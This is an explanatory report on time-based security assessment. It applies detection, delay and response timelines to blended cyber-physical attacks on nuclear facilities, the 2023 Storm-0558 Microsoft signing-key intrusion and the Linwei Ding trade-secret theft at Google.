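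Staged attacks also help account for thefts that staff never detect. Suppose staff miss six of 60 staged thefts and find the other 54 after five hours on average. With 24 hours of delay and a four-hour response, staff must detect a theft within 20 hours to respond in time. The share found within 20 hours, at most 54 of 60 or 90 percent, is more useful than the average detection time. Sandia calls this share the probability of interruption.

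Adding up times also assumes that one step ends before the next begins. Overlap among the defender's steps does little harm, because the sum then overestimates the time they need. An administrator who starts disconnecting machines while a colleague is still studying the alarm will finish sooner than D + R. Overlap among the attacker's steps is more dangerous because it shortens the delay. Suppose the 24 hours of delay consist of three barriers of eight hours each, and a team of attackers can work on two of them at once. The delay falls to 16 hours, the deadline for detection falls from 20 hours to 12, and the attackers' chance of success rises from 8 percent to 22. The analyst can account for this by working out which steps must wait for others and counting only the longest chain, as project managers do when they estimate how soon a building can be finished.

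An attacker who adapts is harder to allow for. In his slides for Hack in Paris, Schwartau notes that where protection is zero, the attacker needs a job that takes less time than D + R. The attacker will choose targets that meet this condition and start on Friday evening. In the game, an attacker who learned the 24-day schedule and timed each success to fall just after a check would hold the system for 35 days out of 60 instead of 23. Checking at random times helps only partly. A 20-day job would be certain to succeed between two checks on a known 24-day schedule, and would still succeed 43 percent of the time against random checks with the same average interval.

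The game lets the attacker change his pace but not his method, since p, d and r are fixed. Farhang and Grossklags's (2017) slides for the paper list random values for all three as future work. Random values would model luck, but not an attacker who deliberately picks the method with the shortest p and the longest d. A network analyst can apply Sandia's weakest-path rule to such an attacker by giving each method its own set of times. The attrition.org review *book review.time based security* found that Schwartau's 1999 book offers no grounded, practical method for applying his ideas to a real network. A list of attack methods with measured times would supply a large part of that method. Against a flaw missing from the list, P may well be zero, and the defender can control only the exposure time.

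## Combined network and physical attacks on one facility

Most protected sites have both a building, which Sandia's method evaluates, and a network, which Schwartau's evaluates. An attacker who breaks into the computers that run the alarms, cameras and door locks can change the figures in a path calculation without touching a physical barrier. In Sandia's pump example, silencing the sensors on the nuclear plant's outer door would leave the fence alarm as the only useful one and cut the probability of interruption from 0.64 to 0.1. Delaying the operator's call to the guards by 105 seconds would have the same effect. Neither attack would show on the plant's diagram, because the doors and walls would be unchanged.

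*Identifying and Defeating Blended Cyber-Physical Security Threats*, by Wyss, Sholander and colleagues, describes two kinds of "blended" attack. In a cyber-enabled physical attack, the attacker uses a computer attack to help carry out a physical one. In a physical-enabled cyber attack, he breaks into a control room to reach a computer. Both stages must succeed, so he will choose a blended attack only if it improves his chances enough to justify the trouble. In the paper's example, an attacker facing a 12-foot wall with a computer-controlled gate can bring a large accomplice to boost him over the wall or a skilled one to open the gate remotely.

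### Two ways to score a blended attack

In *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, Gordon and Wyss (2005) tested two ways of adding networks to Sandia's calculation. Their imaginary site has a fence, a portal and a vault. The attacker needs 1, 20 and 9 minutes to get through them, with detection probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. The guards need 30 minutes on average to respond, the same as the attacker's total. One network controls the fence's sensor and its delay, and a second controls the sensors at the portal and the vault.

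The attacker can go straight to the fence, or he can first break into either network or both. Gordon and Wyss assume that he knows whether the break-in worked before he starts the physical attack, and that everything a captured network controls fails completely. They leave out network-only attacks because the attacker's aim is to reach the target, such as a water valve. They assume that the guards win any fight.

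The Bounding Analysis Approach removes whatever the captured network controls, runs EASI on what is left, and combines the two results:

P_E = 1 − (1 − P_EP)(1 − P_EC)

P_EP is the effectiveness of the remaining physical protection, and P_EC is the probability that the network's protection keeps the attacker out. The Expected Value Approach multiplies each input the network controls by P_EC before running EASI. If P_EC is 0.25, the fence's probability of detection falls from 0.3 to 0.075 and its delay falls from 60 seconds to 15.

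Gordon and Wyss chose the values of P_EC arbitrarily, making the second network harder to defeat than the first and the pair harder still. If the first network holds 25 percent of the time, the second holds 50 percent and at least one of the two holds 62 percent. Running EASI on their inputs, with a 30 percent spread on every time, gives roughly these scores:

| Networks the attacker goes for first | Site's score once he controls them | Bounding, first network holds 10% | Bounding, first network holds 25% | Expected value, first network holds 25% |
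|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| First | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The attacker picks the lowest score in a column. With the bounding method, he breaks into the first network if it holds only 10 percent of the time, and ignores both networks if it holds 25 percent of the time. He switches at about 13 percent. Gordon and Wyss describe the same switch and prefer the bounding method because it shows when an attacker would ignore the networks. The expected-value method can't show this because multiplying by P_EC always lowers the site's score, so a blended attack always looks better to the attacker than a physical attack alone.

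### When the break-in fails

The two methods differ mainly in how they treat a failed network attack. The bounding formula counts it as a success for the defender, as if the attacker had given up. But P_EC is the probability that the network deters the attacker or keeps him out, and an attacker who is kept out may not be caught. Wyss and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker whose first stage fails can still try a purely physical attack, but they multiply the probabilities in the same way.

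Suppose the first network stops 25 percent of attacks, and the adversary falls back on the fence when his network attack fails. Three times in four he controls the network and the site scores 0.09. One time in four he does not, and it scores 0.22. The average is 0.12, the same as the expected-value figure, so trying the network first is never worse for him than going straight to the fence. The bounding figure of 0.32 is justified only if a failed attempt alerts somebody who then prevents the assault. A site that wants credit for that figure has to show that its staff notice failed attempts and act on them.

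A plain assault scores only 0.22 because the assumed response time is 30 minutes. If the guards took 15 minutes, the score would rise to about 0.66. But an attacker who controls both networks switches off every sensor, so the guards never set out. If the first network keeps the attacker out 10 percent of the time, the site's score with the faster guards is only 0.46, the chance that at least one network keeps the attacker out. Placing the guards next to the vault would not raise it. Gordon and Wyss conclude that a site gains little from strengthening its networks while its physical security is poor, or from strengthening its physical security while its networks are poorly protected.

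None of these figures was measured. Sandia National Laboratories' *Emulytics for Cyber-Enabled Physical Attack Scenarios* (2015) confirmed weaknesses in a representative protection system, which supports the assumption that such break-ins are possible but doesn't provide a value for P_EC.

### Network steps on the attacker's route

Gordon and Wyss give the network attack a probability but no duration. The Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool (PACRAT), a 2013 prototype from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives each network safeguard a delay and a chance of detection, as it would a door. *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, by MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, describes how the tool works.

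The analyst draws a single map of the site, where each area is either a room or a network zone, such as a level of access permission. One-way connections join the areas, including rooms and network zones to each other, and the safeguards lie along these connections. Reaching one area can change safeguards elsewhere. For example, an intruder who gets into the access-control server weakens every password-controlled lock on the site.

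A simulated attacker then tries to reach the target many times. He picks the stealthiest option at each safeguard until something detects him, and the fastest from then on. The response time starts at the first detection, and the attack succeeds if he reaches the target before it runs out. For theft, he must also get out.

The first target was a switch in an electrical substation that an attacker could open by hand or by computer. MacDonald and colleagues published invented values for the safeguards, which show how protection can fail differently on the physical and network routes. If the unit is minutes, as in their example of an office door, the fence delays an intruder for 15 seconds and the card-lock door for 45. A vibration sensor detects him 90% of the time, but he then needs only one more minute. Each of three network safeguards delays a detected intruder for six minutes but detects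 him only 25% of the time.

Suppose an attacker must pass all three network safeguards, each raises an alarm as he passes it, and the response takes ten minutes. Only the first alarm is timely, because the attacker still has 12 minutes of work left after it, but only six after the second. The probability of interruption is therefore 0.25 on the network route, while on the physical route it is zero. The defender needs delay at the fence and detection on the network.

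The values are clearly placeholders. All three network safeguards have the same figures. A stealthy intruder gets past each in three minutes and a hurried one in six, although the hurried intruder is supposed to choose the fastest method. MacDonald and colleagues say that data on delay and detection are widely available for physical components but not for network ones, and they leave the measurements to later work.

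PACRAT's main output is a map of the connections that successful attackers used most often. The paper gives no effectiveness score for any site. Its one concrete finding is that a site was much more secure than its operators had assumed, because its alarm and access control systems were separate. Separation helps because, in Gordon and Wyss's model, an attacker who captures one of two separate networks can open the doors or silence the alarms, but not both.

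The simulation does not fix the attacker's route in advance, so it can find routes that a planner would not think of, provided the connections are on the map. But how often a route succeeds in simulated runs is a different measure from Sandia's weakest path, because an attacker who has studied the site would take the best route every time, even if the simulation rarely found it. MacDonald and colleagues note that an analyst can pick out such rare successes by route length, attack duration or other criteria.

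### An intruder who waits

Adding up delays makes sense for a burglar because he does everything in one visit. If he cuts the fence in March and comes back in September, somebody will probably have repaired it. A network intruder can finish one step in March, leave no visible damage and return when the rest of the plan is ready.

With PACRAT's invented values, an attacker working at full speed needs 18 minutes to defeat the three network safeguards and one more to get through the fence and the locked door. The 19-minute total is longer than a ten-minute response. But if he defeats the network safeguards in March and reaches the fence in September, only one minute of delay remains when the guards' clock starts.

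An attacker who waits can also defeat the barriers out of order. On the analyst's diagram, the vault lies behind the fence, so an attacker detected at the fence still faces the vault's full delay. If he has already taken control of the vault's lock through the network, he has removed that delay before he arrives, and the critical detection point is no longer where the diagram shows it.

A related weakness is that PACRAT fixes the chance of detection at 0.25 whether the intruder stays on the network for three minutes or six months, although staff who search the network regularly have more chances to find someone who stays longer. PACRAT also assumes that an alarm on the network starts a response that stops the whole attack, but an administrator who cleans an infected server before the break-in has not caught the people who will carry it out.

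Snell and Rivers, in *The Treatment of Blended Attacks in Nuclear Security Effectiveness Assessments*, split the attack into two phases instead of forcing it onto one timeline. Snell worked at Sandia and Rivers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The first phase is a long, stealthy preparation, for which they ask only whether the defender detects it. The second is the assault, which they time in the usual way, assuming that the preparation succeeded:

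P_E(total) = 1 − (1 − P_DS)(1 − P_EO)

P_DS is the probability that the defender detects the preparation, and P_EO is the effectiveness of the protection during the assault. The formula has the same form as the bounding formula, but P_DS counts only cases where the defender catches the intruder, which removes the problem of the failed break-in. More preparation weakens the site and lowers P_EO, but it also raises P_DS by giving the defender more chances to detect it.

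Tavares, Albuquerque and Giozza (2022), in *Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system under a cyber-physical attack*, calculated how effective security at a fictional research reactor would be against attackers on 36 routes, with guards 150 seconds away. The reactor has a double fence with infrared sensors, and operators check the area on cameras. With everything working, the lowest effectiveness on any route is 0.90. When a network attack defeats the cameras, the probability of detection at the double fence falls from 0.8 to 0.02, and the lowest effectiveness is 0.54. Nearly all of the remaining effectiveness comes from patrols and watchtowers further out. Both results may be slightly high, since the site has 10 armed responders and the calculation used the chance of winning the fight with 12.

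Without reliable cameras, sensors can still raise alarms, but nobody can assess them properly, as at Y-12. A tampered camera may be worse than a broken one, because Y-12's procedure sent an officer to look when a camera was out, and nobody has a reason to go when the camera seems to work.

Tavares and colleagues assume that the network attack succeeds. Snell and Rivers's formula gives the probability of detecting the preparation, P_DS, at which the blended attack loses its advantage. Setting 1 − (1 − P_DS)(1 − 0.54) equal to 0.90 gives a P_DS of about 0.78. If staff searched the cameras' network every week and each search had a 10 percent chance of finding the tampering, the cumulative chance of detection would reach that level in the fifteenth week. An attacker who tampered with the cameras and waited longer than that would do better to attack the fence without preparation. He can avoid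 this by keeping a quiet foothold on the network and tampering with the cameras only on the night of the attack, so the searches must be able to find the foothold.

Some preparation steps have no definite duration, such as waiting for the next shipment of nuclear material. Snell and Rivers, who give this example, accept that the result may then be a range. In Gordon and Wyss's facility, if the guards might need anywhere from 15 to 30 minutes, the score against a plain assault would be between 0.22 and 0.66. That range reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to certify much.

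They also allow for more than one response. Security guards and the plant's operators each have their own timeline, and an alarm counts as timely if it comes early enough for either group to respond. They model the network attack using Sandia's treatment of insiders, with the hacker as one more insider helping the team outside.

Even so, they don't expect the method to cover everything, and recommend using it alongside general rules for protecting digital equipment. Following such rules can take a lot of work. NRC inspectors found up to 2,500 critical digital assets at a single site, and the original approach required assessing 148 security controls for each, or up to 370,000 checks.

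### Losing parts of the system

In Sandia's *Resilience-Based Performance Measures for Next-Generation Systems Security Engineering* (2021), Williams, Adams and colleagues point out that the standard path calculation assumes detection, delay and response are independent. They modelled the data, power and human links in the security system of a fictional nuclear plant, and destroyed links at random until almost no signals reached the alarm stations. Averaged over 64 simulations, the number of signals did not fall in proportion to the number of broken links, partly because a junction box that loses power also cuts off every sensor connected to it. The simulation did not include an intruder, and an attacker would choose which links to break.

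The slides for *Cyber-Physical Blended Attacks* (Moosir, 2024) describe a model of a microreactor site at Sandia in which attackers assault the site while a network attack disables parts of its protection system. Losing door readers or the microwave and vibration sensors had minimal effect, and losing cameras had a moderate one. Losing the hydraulic vehicle barriers or the remotely operated weapons had a severe effect.

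This ranking seems to contradict the reactor study, in which losing the cameras led to a 36-point drop. One possible reason is that an armed assault on a small site is hard to miss even without sensors, so delay and response decide the outcome. The slides give categories instead of probabilities, so they can't settle the question. Because Moosir's system is wired, an attacker also has to be on site to tamper with the sensors, and so has much less time to wait than a remote intruder would. Moosir recommends building in physical obstacles, and simple ones can't be hacked because they have no computer.

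A response can sometimes help the attacker, although timeline models normally assume it cannot. *Safety Graph* (2026) gives an example from an industrial process, where the physical harm is a ruptured reactor vessel and the attack involves no physical intrusion. The model combines network attack steps, equipment faults and the plant's safety measures in one graph. In the example, a safety check brings a previously disconnected workstation into use, and the attacker can then use it to go further. Two earlier models that left out the safety measures had missed this path. Schwartau's reaction matrix, which lists in advance what an administrator will do about each alarm, would need checking for the same problem, because a reaction that connects a spare machine or opens an emergency account could shorten the delay the attacker still faces.

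## A stolen Microsoft signing key: attack steps with no delay

An intruder who captures a site's access-control server removes several barriers at once. In 2023 a stolen key did the same to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for companies and governments. Hackers used the key to enter the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft called the group Storm-0558, now calls it Antique Typhoon, and believes it is based in China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts.

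### How one key opened every mailbox

When a user signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that names the user, and signs it with a private key. The mail service checks the signature with the matching public key and opens the mailbox. In 2023 the service did not check whether the identity system had issued the token, so anyone with the private key could make a working token for any user almost instantly.

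Storm-0558's key was meant only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Microsoft kept consumer and enterprise accounts in separate systems with separate keys, but in 2018 it began publishing both sets of public keys in one list. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), its standard code for checking tokens confirmed that a signature was genuine but not which system the key belonged to. Developers who moved the mail service to the shared list in 2022 assumed that the code checked both. From then on, without Microsoft's knowledge, a consumer key could be used to open almost any organization's mail.

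The key was also too old. Microsoft created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but the mail service still accepted its signatures more than two years later. Staff had replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped after this work led to a major outage in 2021. The Board found that Microsoft had no automatic alert to warn its teams when these keys were too old.

### The intrusion in dates

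The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. On 15 June 2023, its security analysts saw unusual access to the department's mail. The next day a rule they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule uses a log of mailbox access, which State had only because it paid for a premium licence. The alerts could have been normal activity, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. At Y-12, by contrast, officers had explained away several genuine alarms.

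| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2023 | First known access to mailboxes |
| 15–16 June | State's analysts see the signs and alert Microsoft |
| 19 June | State confirms that hackers have been in six of its mailboxes |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers that the hackers are signing their own tokens |
| 27 June | Microsoft blocks tokens signed with the key from organizations' mail |
| 3 July | Microsoft blocks the remaining tokens for consumer accounts |

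The start date is uncertain. Microsoft (2023) gave 15 May in its first public statement, but the Board heard that the access may have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept these logs for 30 days. State called on 16 June, 32 days after 15 May, so the date may partly reflect where the records began. The date has some independent support. Microsoft (2023), in a technical analysis published on 14 July, reported that the group began using dedicated servers for its forged tokens on 15 May, though it had used some of its other servers since March.

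Accounts also differ on when the access ended. The Board says the key was invalidated on 24 June, two days before it says Microsoft discovered the hackers were using it. Microsoft dates its own measures to 26, 27 and 29 June and 3 July. The block on 27 June is the better end date for organizations' mail. It gives 43 days of access, which fits the Board's statement that the hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks (42 days). Ending on 24 June would give only 40 days.

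These dates give the detection time (D) and response time (R), taking detection as the day the defender learned of an attack. The figures are minimums, because access may have started earlier than recorded.

| Whose mail | First known access | Defender knew | D | Access blocked | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All victims together | 15 May | 19 June | 35 days | 27 June | 8 days |
| Commerce Department | 6 June | 23 June | 17 days | 27 June | 4 days |
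| State Department | 13 June | 19 June | 6 days | 27 June | 8 days |

Such a figure can easily be wrong, as it was at the Commerce Department. Microsoft first told the department that the hackers had got in on 21 June, which implied a detection time of two days. Later logs showed that they had first got in on 6 June.

The delay, P, is harder to estimate because nobody has published how long the hackers needed to empty a mailbox. They had scripts that downloaded messages and attachments, so it probably took minutes or hours, which is close to zero compared with a D + R of 43 days.

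Most of the response time went on diagnosis. Microsoft first assumed that malware on customers' devices was stealing genuine tokens. On its advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting devices from victims, but this did not help explain the attack. Microsoft took a week from State's confirmation to find out that the hackers were forging tokens, and then blocked them within a day. Unlike the guards in Sandia's examples, who know what to do once they know where the burglar is, the defenders here knew about the intruders but not how to shut them out. The hackers got into six more State mailboxes between 21 and 24 June.

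### What nobody established

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked after a signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a snapshot of its memory containing the key. By this explanation, staff moved the snapshot to the corporate network, where the hackers found it through an engineer's account they had taken over. Microsoft corrected the explanation in March 2024 because it had not found a snapshot containing the key, but it still considered an operational error the leading hypothesis.

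The hackers had certainly been in Microsoft's corporate network from April to August 2021. But the Board noted that Microsoft had no direct evidence linking that intrusion to the key, and could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. In *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft still wrote about the methods it "suspects" the hackers used.

The theft of the key therefore has no usable timeline. If the 2021 theory is right, Microsoft took 22 to 26 months to discover the theft. Otherwise, the theft could have happened at any time after 2016. Nobody knows whether, or for how long, Microsoft's isolated signing environment delayed the thieves. Because of this gap, the Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

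### What a credential removes

A credential, such as a password, token or signing key, proves to a computer who someone is. An attacker who has one passes without delay through every layer that accepts it. If Sandia's saboteur had a credential that opened every barrier on his route to the pump, the only delay left would be the 20 seconds he needs to destroy the pump. The guards need 120 seconds, so the probability of interruption would be zero even if every sensor detected him.

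The credential also lowers the chance of detection, because its use looks authorised. The 90 percent chance of detection in Sandia's stolen-credential example can't apply to a program that checks signatures, because a signature made with the real key is valid.

Some detection can still work if it depends on something other than the credential. The State Department's rule was based on how programs normally used its mailboxes rather than on whether a token was valid. The tokens also contained a mistake, since no Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key. Once Microsoft looked for this mismatch, it could identify all the hackers' requests that followed the pattern. The Board concluded that an alert for tokens that did not match how Microsoft generated them would probably have let the company stop or detect the intrusion on its own.

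An analyst can't count on many such signals. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes State's discovery without naming the department. HealthITSecurity's *CISA Warns Critical Infrastructure of APT Actors Targeting Outlook Online* reports that the two agencies knew of no other log that would have detected the activity.

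### Flaws that nobody knows about

A zero-day attack, which exploits an unknown flaw, affects the timeline in much the same way. The flawed layer delays the attacker little or not at all, and security products that look for known attacks are unlikely to recognise the attack. Microsoft's failure to check which system a key belonged to was a flaw of this kind. If Microsoft had checked, the stolen key would have opened only consumer accounts. The Board reports Microsoft's guess that the hackers discovered the flaw by trial and error.

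The owner of a stolen key can cancel it as soon as he knows about the theft, but a software flaw stays open until someone writes a fix and installs it everywhere. A key can also have an expiry date, unlike a flaw that nobody has found. If Microsoft had retired its key in 2021 as planned, the thieves could not have used it in 2023, even if nobody had discovered the theft.

A flaw affects every copy of a product, so a site that uses the same firewall at three layers has three layers that fail together. Buying firewalls from different makers would help with that, but not if one administrator's password opened all three.

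Attacks that exploit flaws may be somewhat easier to notice because they often involve unusual input or crash a program, but an examiner would need tests to estimate the probability of detecting them.

### Three layers and one credential

Analysts usually calculate delay by adding up the time an intruder needs to get through each layer. If three layers take four hours each and the defender needs six hours for detection and response, the delay is 12 hours and the defence passes with six hours to spare.

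Now suppose each layer has a 10 percent chance of not delaying the intruder at all, because he has a credential for it or knows of a flaw in it. The 10 percent figure is invented. If one layer fails this way, eight hours of delay remain and the defender still wins, but if two do, four hours remain and the intruder wins.

If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail is:

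3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If a single credential opens all three, they fail together, and the defence fails 10 percent of the time.

| Delay the intruder faces | Layers fail independently | One credential opens all three |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 72.9% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 24.3% | 0 |
| 4 hours | 2.7% | 0 |
| None | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average delay | 10.8 hours | 10.8 hours |
| Defence fails | 2.8% | 10% |

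Each layer adds an average of 3.6 hours in both columns, so both designs have the same average delay, 10.8 hours, which no intruder ever faces. An analyst who compared that average with six hours would pass both designs by the same margin, although one fails more than three times as often.

Adding another layer, the usual remedy, works only when the layers fail independently. In that case, a fourth layer of four hours cuts the failure rate from 2.8 percent to 0.4 percent. If one credential opens every layer, including the new one, the rate stays at 10 percent. Real systems probably fall between these two cases. Suppose one credential opens everything 5 percent of the time, and each layer also fails independently often enough to bring its total failure rate to 10 percent. A three-layer defence then fails 5.8 percent of the time, and adding more layers cannot bring that below 5 percent.

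One credential can also open security layers in many organizations. In October 2026, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* described how a group compromised ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The group then abused application credentials, which programs use to sign in, across Microsoft 365 systems.

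Separate credentials, however, are safer only if the defence can survive the loss of one. The calculation assumed that detection and response take six hours even when the intruder looks like an authorised user. If his credential delays detection by two hours or more, the eight hours left after one layer fails are no longer enough. The defence with independent layers then fails whenever any layer does, which is 27 percent of the time, while the design with one credential still fails 10 percent of the time. An owner who separates credentials should therefore measure detection time against an intruder who has a valid one.

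### Assuming no delay

Schwartau recommends setting P to zero and shortening the exposure time, D + R. A shorter exposure would have reduced the harm in the Exchange case, because new mail arrived every day. The hackers were reading State's mail just before the secretary of state's trip to Beijing, and an earlier block would have kept them from reading the latest messages.

State's analysts based their alerts on three years' experience with unusual mailbox access. The Board heard that few organizations analysed the mailbox log in detail and that smaller ones would find it difficult. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide security logs without extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It also wanted them to link all the tokens from one sign-in so that an investigator can trace them. This link should shorten the response, since Microsoft spent a week on the wrong explanation.

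The owner can also limit the exposure without detecting anything, by replacing keys often. If a stolen key stops working after a remaining life L, then:

E = min(D + R, L)

If Microsoft had replaced its signing keys monthly, as the Board suggested, the thieves could have used any one key for about a month at most, instead of years. The mail service would also have had to stop accepting old keys. Microsoft described the stolen key as inactive, but the service still accepted it.

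None of this protects a file that a thief needs to copy only once.

### Delays that no credential removes

A better addition to the three layers would be a step that takes the same time for everyone. Suppose that anyone who wants to export a file has to wait eight hours, and that the request alerts the file's owner at once. An intruder whose credential opens all three layers would then face eight hours of delay instead of none. If the defender still needs six hours, the failure rate drops from 10 percent to zero, which adding ordinary layers never achieved.

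However, the defender may need more than six hours. State Department analysts took four days, over a holiday weekend, to get from the first signs to confirmation, and an eight-hour wait would be far too short for that. Authorised users also have to wait, so a delay is practical for rare actions such as exporting a signing key, but not for reading email.

The wait also has to be one that administrators can't shorten. If an administrator can set it to zero in a settings menu, so can anyone with that administrator's password. Hardware limits are stronger because a cable's maximum data rate is the same no matter who has signed in.

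Requiring a second person's approval means one credential is no longer enough, but an attacker may trick both people in the same way. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) described hackers who set up their own sign-in method on victims' accounts and then took mail and files. TechRadar's *Microsoft Cloud accounts stolen in highly complex impersonation and passkey phishing campaign* reported that the hackers phoned employees, pretended to be the IT help desk and sent them to a fake sign-in page. In some cases they sent similar messages to more people from accounts they had already captured. An approver has little reason to doubt a request from a colleague's real account, so he should confirm it in person or by calling a number he already has, and the time this takes counts as delay.

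Several of the Board's recommendations add a second obstacle instead of a delay. Google records most of the credentials it issues in a database and checks them against it, so a forger would have to get into the database too. Amazon's customers sign each request separately, and each signature is valid only for that action. If a key belongs to one customer, a thief who steals it can reach only that customer.

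A hardware security module is a device that signs data without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the computer next to it may still get it to sign tokens, but only while he stays in the network. That gives defenders more chances to find him, and his access ends when they remove him. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it had moved its signing keys into such modules and into isolated memory, with automatic key replacement. By November 2025, it had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign enterprise tokens to a service that protects data in memory. If the crash theory is right, this would close the route the thieves took. The Board accepted that hardware security modules may not be able to handle the largest systems.

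### Testing with the credential given away

Examiners can avoid guessing the 10 percent by running an assumed-breach test, in which they give the testers a password, a key or a foothold inside the network at the start. They then measure how much delay remains and how long the staff take to notice and stop the testers.

The investigation of the 2023 intrusion included something close to this. CISA wanted to re-enact the attack but could not forge a token without the stolen key, so its staff created similar tokens by signing in normally and then copied mail the way the hackers had. The Board reports that later analysis of the hackers' tools confirmed that the rest of the re-enactment was accurate. CISA concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the mailbox log. This result is valuable because it means defenders can use the log to detect such an attack whatever key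 the intruder has. However, CISA did not publish a detection time, and by then Microsoft already knew what to look for.

Microsoft had already adopted "assume breach" before the intrusion and cited it as a reason for its rule that keys should not leave the isolated environment. But a rule against losing a key doesn't show what happens after someone loses it. If testers had received a consumer signing key and permission to try it on every service, they would probably have found that it gave access to enterprise mail and that nobody at Microsoft received an alert.

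The test gives an answer for the three layers without using probabilities. If one credential opens all three, testers who have it face no delay, and the defence fails. If each layer has its own credential, testers who start with any one of them still face eight hours of delay. The examiner can then certify that the defence survives the theft of any single credential, if staff stop testers who have one in less than eight hours. The defence would not survive the theft of two. Since staff will be quicker on some days than others, the examiner needs several unannounced tests for each credential.

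The same test partly covers unknown flaws. The owner can't give the testers a flaw that nobody has found, but can let them through every layer that runs a particular product and see what protection remains.

The certificate would not cover the probability of such a theft, which matters less for the most capable attackers. A random 10 percent chance is a poor model of an intelligence service that has wanted a particular key for years. The Board notes that Google linked the group to hackers who had targeted authentication systems since 2009.

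The examiner also depends on the owner's list of credentials, which may be incomplete even though keys and accounts are easier to list than unknown software flaws. A list of Microsoft's active keys in early 2023, for example, might well have left out one that the company had meant to retire two years earlier.

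## An engineer copying files at Google: the insider case

An insider can use the credentials his employer gave him. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, was allowed to read confidential documents about the company's AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied more than 1,000 files to a personal account over almost a year, and during that time took a job at a Chinese technology company without telling Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets.

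The files were design documents for Google's own AI chips, its machines built around another company's graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They might help someone build a better cluster, but they did not include model weights, so nobody could run a Google model with them.

### Nineteen months on the clock

Ding copied text from the source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own Google Cloud account. Google had a data loss prevention system that monitored transfers out of its network, but prosecutors say this method got past it.

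Ding made a series of uploads between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Google noticed a later upload, which he made from China to a second account on 2 December 2023. By 8 December a Google investigator was questioning him. Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier files. On about 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It cut off his network access, searched records of his past activity and found the earlier uploads.

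| | Uploads from May 2022 | Upload of 2 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google knew | 29 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 |
| Detection time (D) | 587 days | 6 days at most |
| Google cut off his access | 29 December 2023 | 29 December 2023 |
| Response time (R) | Less than a day | 21 days |

The delay was at most the few minutes it takes to copy and upload a document. For the first series of files, the detection time, D, was so long that the response time made no difference, because the last of those files had left Google 241 days before detection.

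Google detected the December upload quickly but then accepted a signed statement from Ding. The records that exposed the earlier uploads on 29 December already existed on 8 December, so searching them that day would probably have exposed those uploads three weeks sooner. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he did this after signing the statement. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

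The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that he took more than 500 files, and prosecutors doubled the figure a year later. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) puts the total at about 14,000 pages. The government singled out 105 of the documents at trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

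The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

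Chhabria's August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called it "systematic" and "brazen". The first description is more worrying for an examiner, because an insider trained by an intelligence service should be more capable than one who used Apple Notes.

### No path to draw

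Sandia's path calculation needs a series of barriers that an attacker meets in order. Ding met none, since reading the documents was part of his job. He also copied the files in many small steps that each looked like ordinary work, so there was no single attack for an alarm to interrupt.

Sandia's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* says that an insider can spread his actions over a long period and in no particular order, so a continuous path may not be relevant. He can also test the alarms by making innocent-looking mistakes and watching what happens.

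One case shows how knowing the rules can help a thief. In January 1979 a temporary worker at a General Electric fuel plant in North Carolina stole about 145 pounds of low-enriched uranium oxide. He drove in with the night shift and showed the guard his driver's licence, which looked like the badge for the area he wanted. He had allegedly done this before. He left just before midnight, after which the plant required people to sign out.

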